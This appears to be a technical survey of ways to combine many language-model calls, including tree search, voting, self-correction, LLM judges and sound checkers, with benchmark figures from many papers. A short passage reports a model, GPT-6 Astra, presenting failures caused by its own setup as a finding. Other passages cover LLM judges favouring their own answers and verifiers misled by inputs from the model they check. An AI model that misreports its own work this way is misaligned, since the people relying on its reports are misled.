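
V is the child's estimated value, N is the number of times the search has visited a state, and w is a setting that controls how much the program explores. The second term is large for children that the search has rarely visited.

Suppose w = 1 and the program has visited a state ten times. It went on to child A eight times, with an average score of 0.7, and to child B twice, with an average of 0.4. The formula gives about 1.24 for A and 1.47 for B, so the program picks B, even though its average is lower. If that attempt scores 0, B's average drops to 0.27 and its total to about 1.16. A's total is now about 1.25, so the program returns to A. The program never rules out a branch for good, whereas a breadth-first search with b = 5 permanently deletes the sixth-best candidate.

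Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, applied this to language models in a framework called Reasoning via Planning (RAP). They argued that a planner has to predict what its actions will do, so they used the same model both to suggest actions and to act as a world model, describing the situation after each action. In Blocksworld, a standard planning test in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks, the model might suggest "pick up the orange block" and then state where all the blocks are after that action. In a mathematics problem, an action is a smaller question, and the new state contains its answer.

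RAP scores steps in several ways, depending on the task. One is the probability the model gives to an action. Another is how consistently the model answers the same subquestion when asked several times. A third is the probability that it answers "Yes" when asked whether a step is correct. For Blocksworld, Hao and colleagues combined the action's probability with the number of goal conditions that the new arrangement meets.

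They tested RAP with LLaMA-33B, an open model from Meta, on problems that require at least two, four or six actions:

| Method | 2 actions | 4 actions | 6 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B, chain of thought | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| LLaMA-33B, at least one of 10 plans right | 23% | 7% | 0% |
| GPT-4, chain of thought | 50% | 63% | 40% |
| LLaMA-33B, RAP with 10 rounds | 100% | 86% | 26% |
| LLaMA-33B, RAP with 20 rounds | 100% | 88% | 42% |

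With the search, a weak model matched or beat GPT-4, but the search also had information that the chains of thought lacked. At every step the program listed only the moves that were legal in the predicted arrangement, and it compared that arrangement with the goal. Some of the gain must come from this knowledge of the rules. On GSM8K, which has no puzzle rules to use, RAP with ten rounds scored 48.6%, barely above the 46.8% from a majority vote over ten chains of thought. Combining the answers from all ten rounds raised RAP's score to 51.6%.

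### Searching with real feedback

If a model wrongly predicts the result of one of its actions, every later step builds on the error. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) replaces these predictions with real results where possible. Its framework, LATS, carries out each action, such as searching Wikipedia or running code, and adds the outcome to the state before the model rates it. The program then combines the rating with a measure of how often the model proposed the same action when sampled repeatedly.

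LATS also adds a reflection phase. After a failed attempt, the model writes a short account of what went wrong and what might work better, and the program includes this account in later prompts.

On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, Zhou and colleagues had the model write tests for its own code and ran every candidate program against them. GPT-3.5 solved 46.9% of the problems with chain of thought, 54.4% with Tree of Thoughts and 83.8% with LATS. With GPT-4, LATS reached 92.7% and Reflexion, which retries and reflects without building a tree, reached 91.0%, so the stronger model got most of the benefit from feedback and retries. Each step in the tree was a complete program, so LATS chose among whole solutions and revised them instead of building one piece by piece.

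A test on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from at least two Wikipedia articles, measured how much each part of LATS contributed. GPT-3.5 attempted 100 questions, and after each attempt the program was told whether the answer was right, which would not happen with a real user's question. With fifty separate attempts per question, the model found the right answer to 38% of the questions. LATS found it for 63% with the same number of attempts. LATS scored 58% without reflection, 42% with depth-first search instead of Monte Carlo tree search, and 37% without the model's ratings. So the search method and the ratings contributed much more than the reflections did.

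LATS used about 173,000 tokens for each question it answered correctly. That is a lot for one question, but less than the 210,000 that Zhou and colleagues measured for a version of Tree of Thoughts with the same access to Wikipedia.

On the Game of 24, GPT-3.5 solved 44% of games with LATS, 40% with RAP and 20% with Tree of Thoughts. LATS had no outside feedback in this test and did only slightly better than RAP, so the gain over Tree of Thoughts probably comes from Monte Carlo tree search, which LATS and RAP both use.

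All these methods need to return to earlier states. In a text puzzle, the program only has to send the model an earlier version of the text. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, it can restart the session. An agent that has sent an email or paid for a flight can't return to the earlier state. Zhou and colleagues list this as one of the main limitations of LATS.

### Merging branches

In a tree, each state has only one parent, so a program can't combine results from two branches. Graph of Thoughts, a 2023 framework by Maciej Besta and colleagues, lets a thought have several parents, so a single call can receive two partial results and produce one that uses both. In the game above, one branch starts with 13 − 9 = 4 and another with 10 − 4 = 6. They use different numbers, so a merging step could multiply their results to get 24, and neither branch would have to find the other's move. It couldn't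 merge 13 − 9 with 4 + 9, because both use the only 9.

A related method for logic problems stores each statement it has verified, so a later statement can draw on several earlier ones. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (Sharon, 2026) classifies the method as a search that builds a graph and never backtracks.

Programs can also merge states that are the same in everything that matters. Each of these pairs of moves leaves 4 and 6:

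- 13 − 9 = 4, then 10 − 4 = 6
- 10 − 4 = 6, then 13 − 9 = 4
- 13 − 10 = 3, then 9 − 3 = 6

A program that doesn't recognize duplicates could give three of its five places to the same position. It only has to compare the remaining numbers to find them. Detecting duplicates is harder when the states are prose, because two chains of reasoning can reach the same point in different words. Sharon lists doing this reliably as an open problem and thinks it could save a great deal of searching.

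### The view from classical search

Search programs are much older than language models, and Sharon describes the newer methods in the older field's terms. The model's proposals serve as the successor function, which lists the states reachable from a given one. Its ratings serve as the heuristic, an estimate of how far a state is from a solution. A goal test decides whether a state is a solution, and a cost function records what it took to reach that state.

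The advantage of these terms is that they come with theorems. The classical algorithm A* always extends the state with the lowest value of

f = g + h

where g is the cost so far and h is the estimated cost still to come. If h is never higher than the true remaining cost, the first solution that A* extends is a cheapest one. A heuristic with this property is called admissible. In Blocksworld, the number of blocks resting on the wrong thing is admissible, because each of them has to move at least once.

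These guarantees don't carry over to tree search with a language model, partly because the ratings usually estimate the chance of success instead of the remaining cost. Sharon notes that a program can convert a probability p into a cost by taking −log p, but the resulting estimate can still be too high. Most of these methods also assign no cost to individual steps, so the cost so far is often missing.

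The search can also miss a solution because the language model suggests only a few moves, and may suggest others if prompted again. A classical program generates every legal move. Even if the right move enters the tree, pruning may remove it. A failure by Tree of Thoughts on a Game of 24 therefore doesn't prove that the game has no solution. A few lines of ordinary code could determine whether one exists by trying all 3,888 ways to play, in well under a second.

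Sharon compared twelve applications of tree search from nine papers. Several used exact calculation to check a finished answer, but none used it to estimate how far a partial solution was from the goal. Those that made such an estimate relied on a model's ratings or probabilities. When solutions took about three steps, as in the Game of 24, the applications compared many partial solutions side by side. On longer problems, they usually followed one path to its end before comparing it with others.

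### Fewer calls

Judging states can take many more calls than proposing them. If every proposal call in the Game of 24 returned eight moves, the first two rounds would take six proposal calls and 144 rating calls. The most direct way to save calls is therefore to skip the ratings.

Pendurkar and Sharon (2026), in *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving*, use the probabilities that the model computes anyway when it writes a thought. They adapted Levin tree search, an algorithm from 2018, which always extends the state with the lowest value of

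cost = depth / probability

The probability of a state is the product of the probabilities of the thoughts that lead to it. The program therefore follows a path while its thoughts remain likely and switches to another branch if they become unlikely. This avoids a weakness of depth-first search, which can use its whole budget below a first choice that was only slightly more promising than the alternative.

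The cost also limits how many states the program extends before it reaches a complete answer. That number never exceeds the lowest cost of any complete answer in the tree. For an answer that takes three thoughts, each with a probability of 0.5, the limit is 3 / 0.125 = 24 states. With probabilities of 0.9 it is four, and with probabilities of 0.1 it is 3,000. But the theorem covers the first complete answer even if it is wrong.

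Pendurkar and Sharon compared Levin tree search with depth-first search on Blocksworld, logic problems and sorting short lists. They used four small models with one to eight billion parameters, and gave both methods a budget large enough for depth-first search to complete an answer to every problem. Levin tree search was more accurate in 21 of 28 comparisons and tied in the other seven. Its largest gain was on the logic problems, where it raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B from 49.0% to 70.4%. Scores were often still low, and no model solved more than a third of even the two-step Blocksworld problems.

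The method depends on the quality of the model's probabilities, which were no help in choosing a branch at the fork of Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-star graphs. Pendurkar and Sharon left out the Game of 24 because over 40% of the moves their smallest model proposed were invalid.

Another way to save calls is to look ahead without keeping a tree. *Non-Myopic Generation of Language Models for Reasoning and Planning* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which the model samples several possible next steps and continues each a few steps further. The program picks one step, favouring those whose continuations the model assigns high probability, and discards the rest. It then repeats this from the chosen step and never goes back. On GSM8K, this method beat RAP's Monte Carlo tree search by 2.4% with about half the computation.

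The same work measured how often ordinary generation misses a more probable solution. With Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a search found a clearly more probable solution for 76.5% of the problems the model got wrong and 57.3% of those it got right. The model therefore often reaches the right answer even when it misses a more probable solution.

A program can also get more out of each call by making the branches differ. Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026), in *STATe-of-Thoughts*, found that random sampling often produces branches with similar content. In their method, the model first picks from a fixed list of approaches, such as arguing by example or writing for a certain age group. The program then starts each branch with words that commit the model to one approach, such as "For example". The model can also stop and answer early to avoid unnecessary steps.

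They tested the branching by generating eight responses to each creative writing prompt and counting how many were really different. At the highest of three temperatures, the average was 4.9 with chosen approaches, 3.0 with separate chains of thought and 2.8 with ordinary Tree of Thoughts. Automatic quality scores also rose. The trees were one step deep, so the test measured the variety of the branches, not the value of a longer search. Many answers are acceptable in creative writing, and a more varied set of first moves may help less in a puzzle with few solutions.

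All the branches of a tree start with the same problem, and many share several steps. Sharon points out that newer systems can store the network's computations for a shared beginning and reuse them, which reduces the computing needed for each call even if the number of calls stays the same.

The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) concludes that tree search works best when a program can reliably check finished answers, as in mathematics and coding. In those fields, researchers routinely report gains of 10% to 40% from methods based on Monte Carlo tree search over greedy decoding, a weak baseline because it makes only one attempt. Typical settings for mathematics are 16 to 128 simulated continuations per problem and trees 8 to 20 steps deep, so the gains require considerable computation.

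Wei and colleagues also describe systems that search mainly during training. They run the search on many problems, collect the best solutions it finds, and train the model on them so that it can learn to write such solutions directly, without a search program when it answers.

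## Votes, self-evaluation and outside checkers

Tree search produces many candidate answers, and so does asking a model the same question a hundred times. The extra candidates help only if the program can identify the better ones. It can choose the most common answer, ask a language model to judge, or run a check that doesn't use a language model.

### Repeated sampling

The simplest multi-call framework sends the same prompt N times and samples an answer each time. Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one of these attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all N fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so

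coverage = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

By this formula, a model that is right 4% of the time would solve 98% of problems within a hundred attempts.

GPT-4 fell far short of that on the Game of 24. Yao and colleagues found that 4% of its chains of thought were correct, but when it generated a hundred chains per game, only 49% of the games had at least one correct chain.

The formula fails because some games were much easier for GPT-4 than others. Suppose it had an 8% chance on half of the games and no chance on the rest. Its average would be 4%, but a hundred attempts at each game would solve nearly all of the first half, so coverage would be about 50%. Attempts at the same problem come from the same network and prompt, so a gap in the model's knowledge or a misleading phrase in the question affects all of them. Across a set of problems, attempts at the same problem therefore tend to succeed or fail together.

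Coverage can still rise substantially. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown and colleagues tested DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real software bugs. The model fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt each. When it made 250 attempts at each bug, at least one attempt worked for 56% of them. But a user would still have to find a working fix among the 250 attempts.

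Majority voting, also called self-consistency, has a model attempt a question many times and returns the most common final answer. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues proposed it for chains of thought in 2022. The right answer wins if it gets more votes than any single wrong answer, even if it gets less than half of the total. If 30% of attempts give the right answer and the rest scatter over twenty wrong ones, the right answer will almost certainly win a large enough vote. But if 40% misread the question in the same way and give the same wrong answer, while 30% are still right, more attempts make that wrong answer more certain to win.

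Voting works well on school mathematics. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested GPT-3.5 on all 1,319 GSM8K test questions. Its accuracy was 76.7% with one answer, 82.5% with a vote among three answers and 88.2% with a vote among nine. On the Game of 24, however, a vote among a hundred chains missed most of the right answers the chains contained.

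Voting also needs answers that can match, and two essays or long programs are rarely the same. Best-of-N avoids this requirement by having an evaluator score each of the N candidates and returning the highest-scoring one. Its accuracy equals coverage if the evaluator is perfect, but is no better than that of a single attempt if the evaluator scores at random.

### When right answers are rare

Suppose a checker accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. How far a user can trust an accepted answer depends on how many of the attempts were right to begin with. Out of 1,000 attempts:

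| | 20% of attempts right | 2% of attempts right |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 180 | 18 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 80 | 98 |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 69% | 16% |

The same checker is fairly useful when one attempt in five is right and nearly useless when one in fifty is. Drawing more samples doesn't change this, because with 100,000 attempts every count in the table would be a hundred times larger and the shares would stay the same. This is a problem for repeated sampling, because people have the most reason to draw many samples when right answers are rare.

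If the checker accepted only 1% of wrong answers, the share of accepted answers that are correct would rise from 16% to 65%. Checking each accepted answer a second time would raise it to 62%, but only if the second check's mistakes were independent of the first's. A second call to the same model may well accept the same wrong answers.

Rejecting right answers does much less harm than accepting wrong ones. Suppose a checker never accepts a wrong answer but rejects one right answer in ten. If 2% of attempts are right, a hundred independent attempts will produce at least one accepted answer 84% of the time, compared with 87% if the checker rejected no right answers.

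### How accurate an evaluator tree search needs

Tree search relies on its evaluator more heavily than best-of-N does, because a bad score partway through can steer the program away from every right answer. Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, measured how accurate the evaluator has to be. CodeLlama-13B, an open model from Meta, wrote database queries and short programs for GSM8K problems. They then compared three ways to use an evaluator's scores:

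- **Re-ranking**, which is best-of-N under another name.
- **Iterative correction**, in which the model revises its best candidate for up to ten rounds.
- **Tree search**, a form of Monte Carlo tree search that builds a program one line or clause at a time.

The researchers controlled the evaluator's accuracy by computing each score from the known solution and then inverting a chosen share of the scores at random. If every candidate is either right or wrong, inverting one score in ten gives the checker in the example above.

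Re-ranking improved steadily as the evaluator became more accurate. Iterative correction was usually no better than re-ranking until the evaluator was perfect. Tree search did worse than both when the evaluator was 80% accurate or less, but it improved sharply at 90% and began to beat them. It was also at least 10 to 20 times slower than the other two methods.

Real evaluators mostly fell short of 90% accuracy. Chen and colleagues showed models pairs of one right and one wrong program and counted how often the right one got the higher score, so guessing would give 50%. On Spider, an easier set of database questions, CodeLlama-13B scored 58.2% and GPT-4 Turbo 76.5%. On Bird, a harder set, CodeLlama-13B did no better than chance. In half of a sample of its mistakes on Bird, it gave the higher score to a query that wouldn't run.

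CodeLlama-13B's accuracy on Bird rose from 49.4% to 79.6% when the program ran the queries, gave a score of zero to any that failed to run, and showed the evaluator what the others returned. Running the queries removes many bad candidates with little computation, but a query can run and still answer the wrong question.

On Spider, CodeLlama-13B answered 62.3% of the questions correctly with a single greedy attempt and no evaluator. The evaluators changed that as follows:

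| Evaluator | Re-ranking | Iterative correction | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 57.5% | 51.7% | 55.5% |
| CodeLlama-13B, with queries run | 65.5% | 62.0% | 62.5% |
| Fine-tuned CodeLlama-13B, with queries run | 70.3% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| Perfect evaluator | 71.0% | 76.0% | 76.2% |

With the weakest evaluator, re-ranking, tree search and iterative correction all did worse than a single attempt. Tree search and iterative correction did significantly better than re-ranking only with the perfect evaluator. In 37 cases, re-ranking with the best evaluator found the correct query and iterative correction didn't. In 15 of these, iterative correction had written a correct query and then replaced it with a wrong one that scored higher.

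These experiments are now dated, and the 90% threshold does not apply in every case. Tree of Thoughts still did fairly well on the Game of 24 with the weaker GPT-3.5 as its judge, perhaps because it kept five states at a time. GPT-4 Turbo already reached 93.8% in the paired comparisons on GSM8K, but it was too expensive for Chen and colleagues to use in the full search.

### Asking a model to correct itself

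In self-correction, the model that wrote an answer also evaluates it. Huang and colleagues used three steps: the model answers, reviews its answer for problems, and answers the question again with the review in front of it. They gave it no outside feedback. Accuracy on GSM8K and on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, changed as follows:

| Model and test | First answer | One round | Two rounds |
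|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| Llama 2 70B, GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

Every model got worse. GPT-3.5 kept its answer to about three quarters of the GSM8K questions. On the rest, it changed right answers to wrong ones more often than it corrected wrong ones.

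Some earlier studies that reported gains from self-correction used the known solutions to stop the model from revising correct answers, which users cannot do when they don't already know the answer. With this help, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.9% to 84.3%.

The wording of the request accounts for some of the loss in accuracy. When GPT-4 Turbo was asked to report "any serious problems", its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 91.5% to 88.0% after one round. A more neutral request to verify the answer lowered it by only half a point. But none of the three requests that Huang and colleagues tried on GPT-4 Turbo raised its accuracy on either test.

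They traced another reported gain from self-correction to a poor first prompt. In a writing task, the model had to include all the concepts it was given, but only the request for feedback made this clear. Once the first prompt stated the requirement, a single call scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%.

Models have since become better at catching their own mistakes while they write, as R1-Zero's tendency to stop at "wait" suggests. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in the chains of thought of open-weight models and let them continue. The models often corrected the errors, sometimes openly and sometimes by continuing with the right value without comment. Some of these models had no special training in long reasoning, so Silver and colleagues think reasoning models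 amplify an ability already present in models without that training.

Training models directly to check solutions also helps. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that after such training, even small models became much more accurate judges of their own solutions and good judges of another model's. The failures that Huang and colleagues found are therefore not a fixed limit on language models. However, tests by Cheng and colleagues showed that a finished wrong answer in the prompt can still mislead even strong models.

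### Newer models as judges

Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, tested judges on harder material than GSM8K. They had six models judge proofs that language models had written for Olympiad problems, and compared the verdicts with those of human experts. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of right proofs accepted and the share of wrong proofs rejected. The 90%-and-10% checker in the example above would score 90%.

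The scores ran from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The task was strict, because on two of the three datasets a proof counted as correct only if the experts had given it full marks. Even so, if 2% of the proofs were correct and a judge was 87.7% accurate on both correct and incorrect proofs, only about 13% of the proofs it accepted would be correct.

The wording of the prompt strongly affected the verdicts. A prompt that demanded strict step-by-step checking made the models reject many correct proofs and lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 percentage points. The smaller models were also less consistent when they judged the same proof three times with the same prompt.

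When the judges accepted a flawed proof, they often either repeated the faulty argument or filled in a missing step themselves without marking the gap as an error. Naik and colleagues made use of the second tendency with a prompt that tells the model to repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was more than trivial.

The best method for the smaller models used twelve calls per proof. Five used the same general prompt, and seven used prompts that targeted particular faults, such as misused theorems. The program accepted a proof if at least eight calls approved it. This raised the balanced accuracy of open models by up to 9 points, and some matched the best models in the study. Repeated judgments can therefore help, especially when the prompts target different kinds of error.

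Improving the model that writes candidate answers may make it harder for an evaluator to spot the wrong ones. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) measured how well explanations from seven models helped three other models tell right answers from wrong ones. On all five benchmarks, explanations from the most accurate models tended to help least, mostly because the judging models were worse at identifying wrong answers when a stronger model had written the explanation.

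### Preferring one's own work

A model that judges its own answers may also favour them because they are its own. This self-preference is hard to measure, because a strong model's answers may actually be better than the others it is judging.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, measured how often each model chose its own answer over another of about equal quality, correcting for general preferences about style and position. To find such pairs, they had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score the answers of 20 models on a ten-point scale, and counted two answers as equal if their average scores differed by no more than a quarter of a point. More capable models were often no less biased, and sometimes more so. Having the judge compare the answers on one quality at a time, such as accuracy or clarity, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

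Hiding which model wrote an answer may do little to reduce a model's bias towards its own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked answers to medical questions, and each ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. Telling the judges which model had written each answer slightly reduced this bias.

Models may instead vote for their own wrong answers because they can't tell that the answers are wrong. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by repeating four earlier studies with an added control. Where a judge had compared its own wrong answer with a better one, they replaced its answer with a wrong answer from another model. If the judge was equally likely to vote for the replacement, self-preference could not be the cause.

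About half of the earlier results lost statistical significance. On a reading test, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 33.5% of being the better choice, 7.6 points less than it gave other models' wrong answers. Some bias remained in other cases. On general requests, Gemma 2 9B gave its own inferior answers a probability of 43.5%, 22.9 points more than it gave comparable answers by other models.

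For a program that relies on a model's judgment, the model's uncertainty is as damaging as its preference for its own answers. If a judge is most likely to accept wrong answers to questions it can't solve, its rate of false acceptances rises where right answers are scarce. The example above assumed that the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers on every problem. The rate may be higher on hard problems, in which case a smaller share of accepted answers would be right than the table suggests.

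Even the newest models produce work that somebody has to check. The research group Epoch AI tested six of them on tasks from its staff's work. Hong reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an example of poor self-evaluation from an earlier round of Epoch's tests. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not produce an answer. The model then reported these failures as a key finding about the systems it was testing, although its own setup had caused them. Asking it to check its arithmetic would not have exposed the mistake, because the error was in how it interpreted the numbers.

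### LLM-Modulo: a loop around a sound checker

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist and prominent sceptic about planning by language models, has proposed leaving the judging of plans to other programs. Kambhampati and colleagues call this arrangement LLM-Modulo and describe it in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024). The model proposes a complete plan, and a set of critics examines it. The program then either accepts the plan or sends the model a list of faults and asks for another.

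In Blocksworld, the main critic can be VAL, a program that validates plans. It needs a formal description of each action, which states what must be true before the action and what changes afterwards. Suppose block A sits on block B, block C stands beside them, and the goal is to have B on C. The loop might run like this:

1. The model proposes to pick up B and put it on C.
2. The validator rejects the first action, because a block can be picked up only if nothing is on top of it, and A is on B.
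3. The program adds this fault to the next prompt.
4. The model proposes to take A off B, put A on the table, pick up B and put it on C.
5. The validator works through all four actions, finds that each is allowed and that B ends up on C, and accepts the plan.

The validator checks a plan by exact calculation, like the arithmetic in the Game of 24, rather than by estimating how promising the plan looks. This takes far less time than a call to a model.

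In the full framework, the language model can also translate its plan into the format a critic requires, help people write the formal description of the task, and judge matters of style for which no exact test exists. Kambhampati and colleagues separate these judgments of style from the critics that decide whether a plan is correct.

With feedback from VAL, GPT-4 solved 82% of Blocksworld problems within 15 rounds and 70% of problems in a delivery task called Logistics. It solved only about 10% in a version of Blocksworld with disguised names for the actions and objects. VAL was just as reliable on this version, but GPT-4 rarely proposed a valid plan.

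LLM-Modulo therefore guarantees that any plan it returns is valid according to the formal description, but not that it will return one. If the model never writes a valid plan, the loop runs until its budget is gone, and there is no way to tell from the failed run whether the problem has no solution or the model failed to find it.

Explanations of what went wrong may matter less than the check itself. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested GPT-4 on the Game of 24, graph colouring and planning. Performance fell sharply when GPT-4 criticised its own answers and rose substantially when a sound checker did so. But asking again until the checker accepted an answer, without giving GPT-4 any criticism, kept most of the benefit. Much of the apparent learning from criticism may thus be repeated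 sampling, with a checker to pick out the correct answers.

### Thought of Search: writing the search program once

LLM-Modulo still calls the model for every problem, often several times. Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2024), in *Thought of Search*, use the model to write a search program and then let that program solve the problems by itself. The model has to supply two pieces of code, the successor function and the goal test. For the Game of 24, they could look like this:

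```
successors(numbers):
    for each ordered pair a, b in numbers:
        rest = the numbers other than a and b
        add rest with a + b
        add rest with a − b
        add rest with a × b
        if b is not 0: add rest with a / b

is_goal(numbers):
    return whether the only number left is 24
```

An ordinary breadth-first or depth-first search does the rest, with no ratings and no further calls to the model.

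Katz and colleagues tried this on the Game of 24, small crosswords, Blocksworld and logic problems. It solved every problem in each collection with only a few calls to the model per collection. They estimated that the earlier methods would need hundreds of thousands of calls and would still be less accurate. People pointed out errors in the model's code during these experiments, but the group later replaced this help with automatic tests that sent the errors back to the model.

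If the code is right, the method offers a stronger guarantee than LLM-Modulo. The search is sound, meaning every answer it returns is a real solution. If there are finitely many states and the search can visit them all, it is also complete, meaning it finds a solution whenever one exists.

Mistakes in the code can break either property. If division rounds down to a whole number, the search is unsound. Given 1, 2, 5 and 12, the program could compute 5 / 2 as 2, multiply by 12 and by 1, and report 24, although the true result is 30. A subtler error makes the search incomplete. The only way to make 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8 is 8 / (3 − 8 / 3), which ordinary computer arithmetic evaluates to slightly less than 24. Unless the code uses exact fractions or allows a small margin, the program will wrongly report that the game has no solution.

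An error of this kind affects every problem the program is used on, but people can find it by reading and testing a few lines. To find the errors of a model that judges each state afresh, they would have to read every answer. The larger limitation is that the number of states usually grows exponentially with the length of the plan, so trying them all soon becomes impossible, even with perfect code. The search then needs a heuristic or some other way to leave out most of the states.

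### Where no sound checker exists

A sound checker can only compare an answer with a specification, so somebody has to get the specification right. If the formal description of a delivery task leaves out that a lorry needs fuel, the plan checker VAL will accept a plan in which the lorry would run out. A proof checker such as Lean accepts only valid formal proofs, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. Test cases for code are a weaker check, because a faulty program can pass all of them.

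The danger grows when the model being checked also prepares the checker's input. *Grading the Graders* (2026) catalogued failures in systems that verify a model's reasoning and traced all of them to the checker's input. One verifier had judged all 42 test cases correctly, but in use it received wrong subproblems from the model it was checking, did not receive the final answer, or had to confirm a condition the model had made up. LLM-Modulo runs a similar risk if a language model translates the user's request into the formal description and nobody reviews the result.

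For many tasks, no specification captures what people want. No program can verify that a story is moving, that a research idea is worth pursuing or that a medical explanation suits a particular patient. Other tasks can be checked only in part. A program can verify that the trains in a travel plan connect, that the museums are open and that the total cost stays within the budget. The traveller has to judge, or a model has to guess, whether four museums in one day would be enjoyable, and the program's guarantee doesn't cover that judgment.

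## Dividing one task among many calls

A reliable checker doesn't help if the model never produces a right answer. On a task of a thousand steps, even a model that rarely errs may make a mistake in every attempt. Some frameworks therefore give each call only part of the task and combine the results. A short part is easier to get right, and the program can check or repeat it without redoing the rest.

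### Smaller questions

*Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) introduced a simple version with two stages. The model breaks a problem into easier questions, then answers them in order. Suppose the problem is to find how many pens Ana keeps if she buys four packs of six and gives away a third of the pens. The first call lists the smaller questions of how many pens she bought and how many she gave away. The second call calculates that she bought 24. The third is given the problem and this answer, and calculates that she gave away 8. The last is given both answers and subtracts to get 16.

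Each of these calls receives the whole problem and all the earlier answers, but has to complete only a small step. The method did much better than chain-of-thought prompting on mathematics and symbol manipulation, and it let models solve harder problems than the examples in their prompts. But a wrong answer to an early question still affects every later call.

*Large Language Model Programs* (2023) gives each call less context. A person writes an ordinary program that calls the model for individual steps, and each call includes only the instructions and text for its own step. To answer a question from a large set of paragraphs, the program first has the model filter out the irrelevant ones. It then searches over which paragraph to show the model for each reasoning step. This prevents a misleading paragraph from affecting calls that don't include it. But someone has to understand the task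 well enough to design the procedure, and the model can't depart from it.

A program can divide a long text in much the same way. *Designing Algorithms Empowered by Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a passcode whose digits are scattered through a long document. The program cuts the document into overlapping chunks, so that a sentence cut off in one chunk is likely to appear whole in another. It calls the model once per chunk to copy out any useful sentences or return "None", and a final call works out the passcode from the copied sentences.

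### Models that call themselves

In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), the model decides how to divide a long input. The program stores the input as a variable in an interactive code session instead of putting it all in the prompt. The model writes code to look at parts of the input, cut it up and call itself on the pieces. *Interactive and Expressive Code-Augmented Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) had already described code sessions that can open further sessions for subtasks and receive their answers.

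Suppose a user wants to know how many of 10,000 customer messages are complaints. The model might write this program:

```
count = 0
for each message in the input:
    answer = call the model: "Is this a complaint?" + message
    if answer is "yes": add 1 to count
print count
```

Each of the 10,000 calls receives one message, and the main call receives only the total, so the input can be much longer than the model could process at once. This also avoids "context rot", the tendency of models to do worse as their input grows. Searching the messages for the word "refund" would be quicker, but it would miss a message such as "this kettle lasted two days".

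Experiments suggest that the code session and the extra calls help in different ways. With the code session alone, models handled inputs beyond their normal limit and beat other general-purpose methods on most long-input tests. The extra calls helped most when much of the input mattered. Qwen3-Coder used them to interpret a text line by line, and without them it had to rely on keywords. On a test that only required finding one hidden fact, ordinary models were already almost perfect.

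The method can also help with long reasoning. On LongCoT-mini, whose problems consist of interdependent subproblems, GPT-5.2 did better with the code session and recursive calls than without them. Some of that gain may come from running code, which calculates exactly, rather than from dividing the work.

By default, only the main model can make calls. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated the experiments with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2 and allowed deeper recursion. The models then made redundant calls and lost track of the required output format, and running time and token use rose sharply.

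*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) describes a related design that needs no code session. The model writes one special marker to open a subproblem and another to return its answer. The program keeps the unfinished contexts in a stack and shows the model only the top one. When the model returns an answer, the program discards the work that produced it and goes back to the context below. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses the same design to study how well models learn to solve problems unlike those in their training.

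This gives a model a partial way to erase what it has written. In the Game of 24, a model could open a subproblem to find out whether 10, 13 and 13 can make 24. It might fill a page with failed attempts, but only the answer "no" would enter the main context. If that answer were wrong, the main context would contain nothing that could reveal the error.

### A million steps without an error

The most extreme division gives each call a single step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies this to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which single models had failed after at most a few hundred moves. The player must move a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With D discs this takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for the 20 discs used in the paper.

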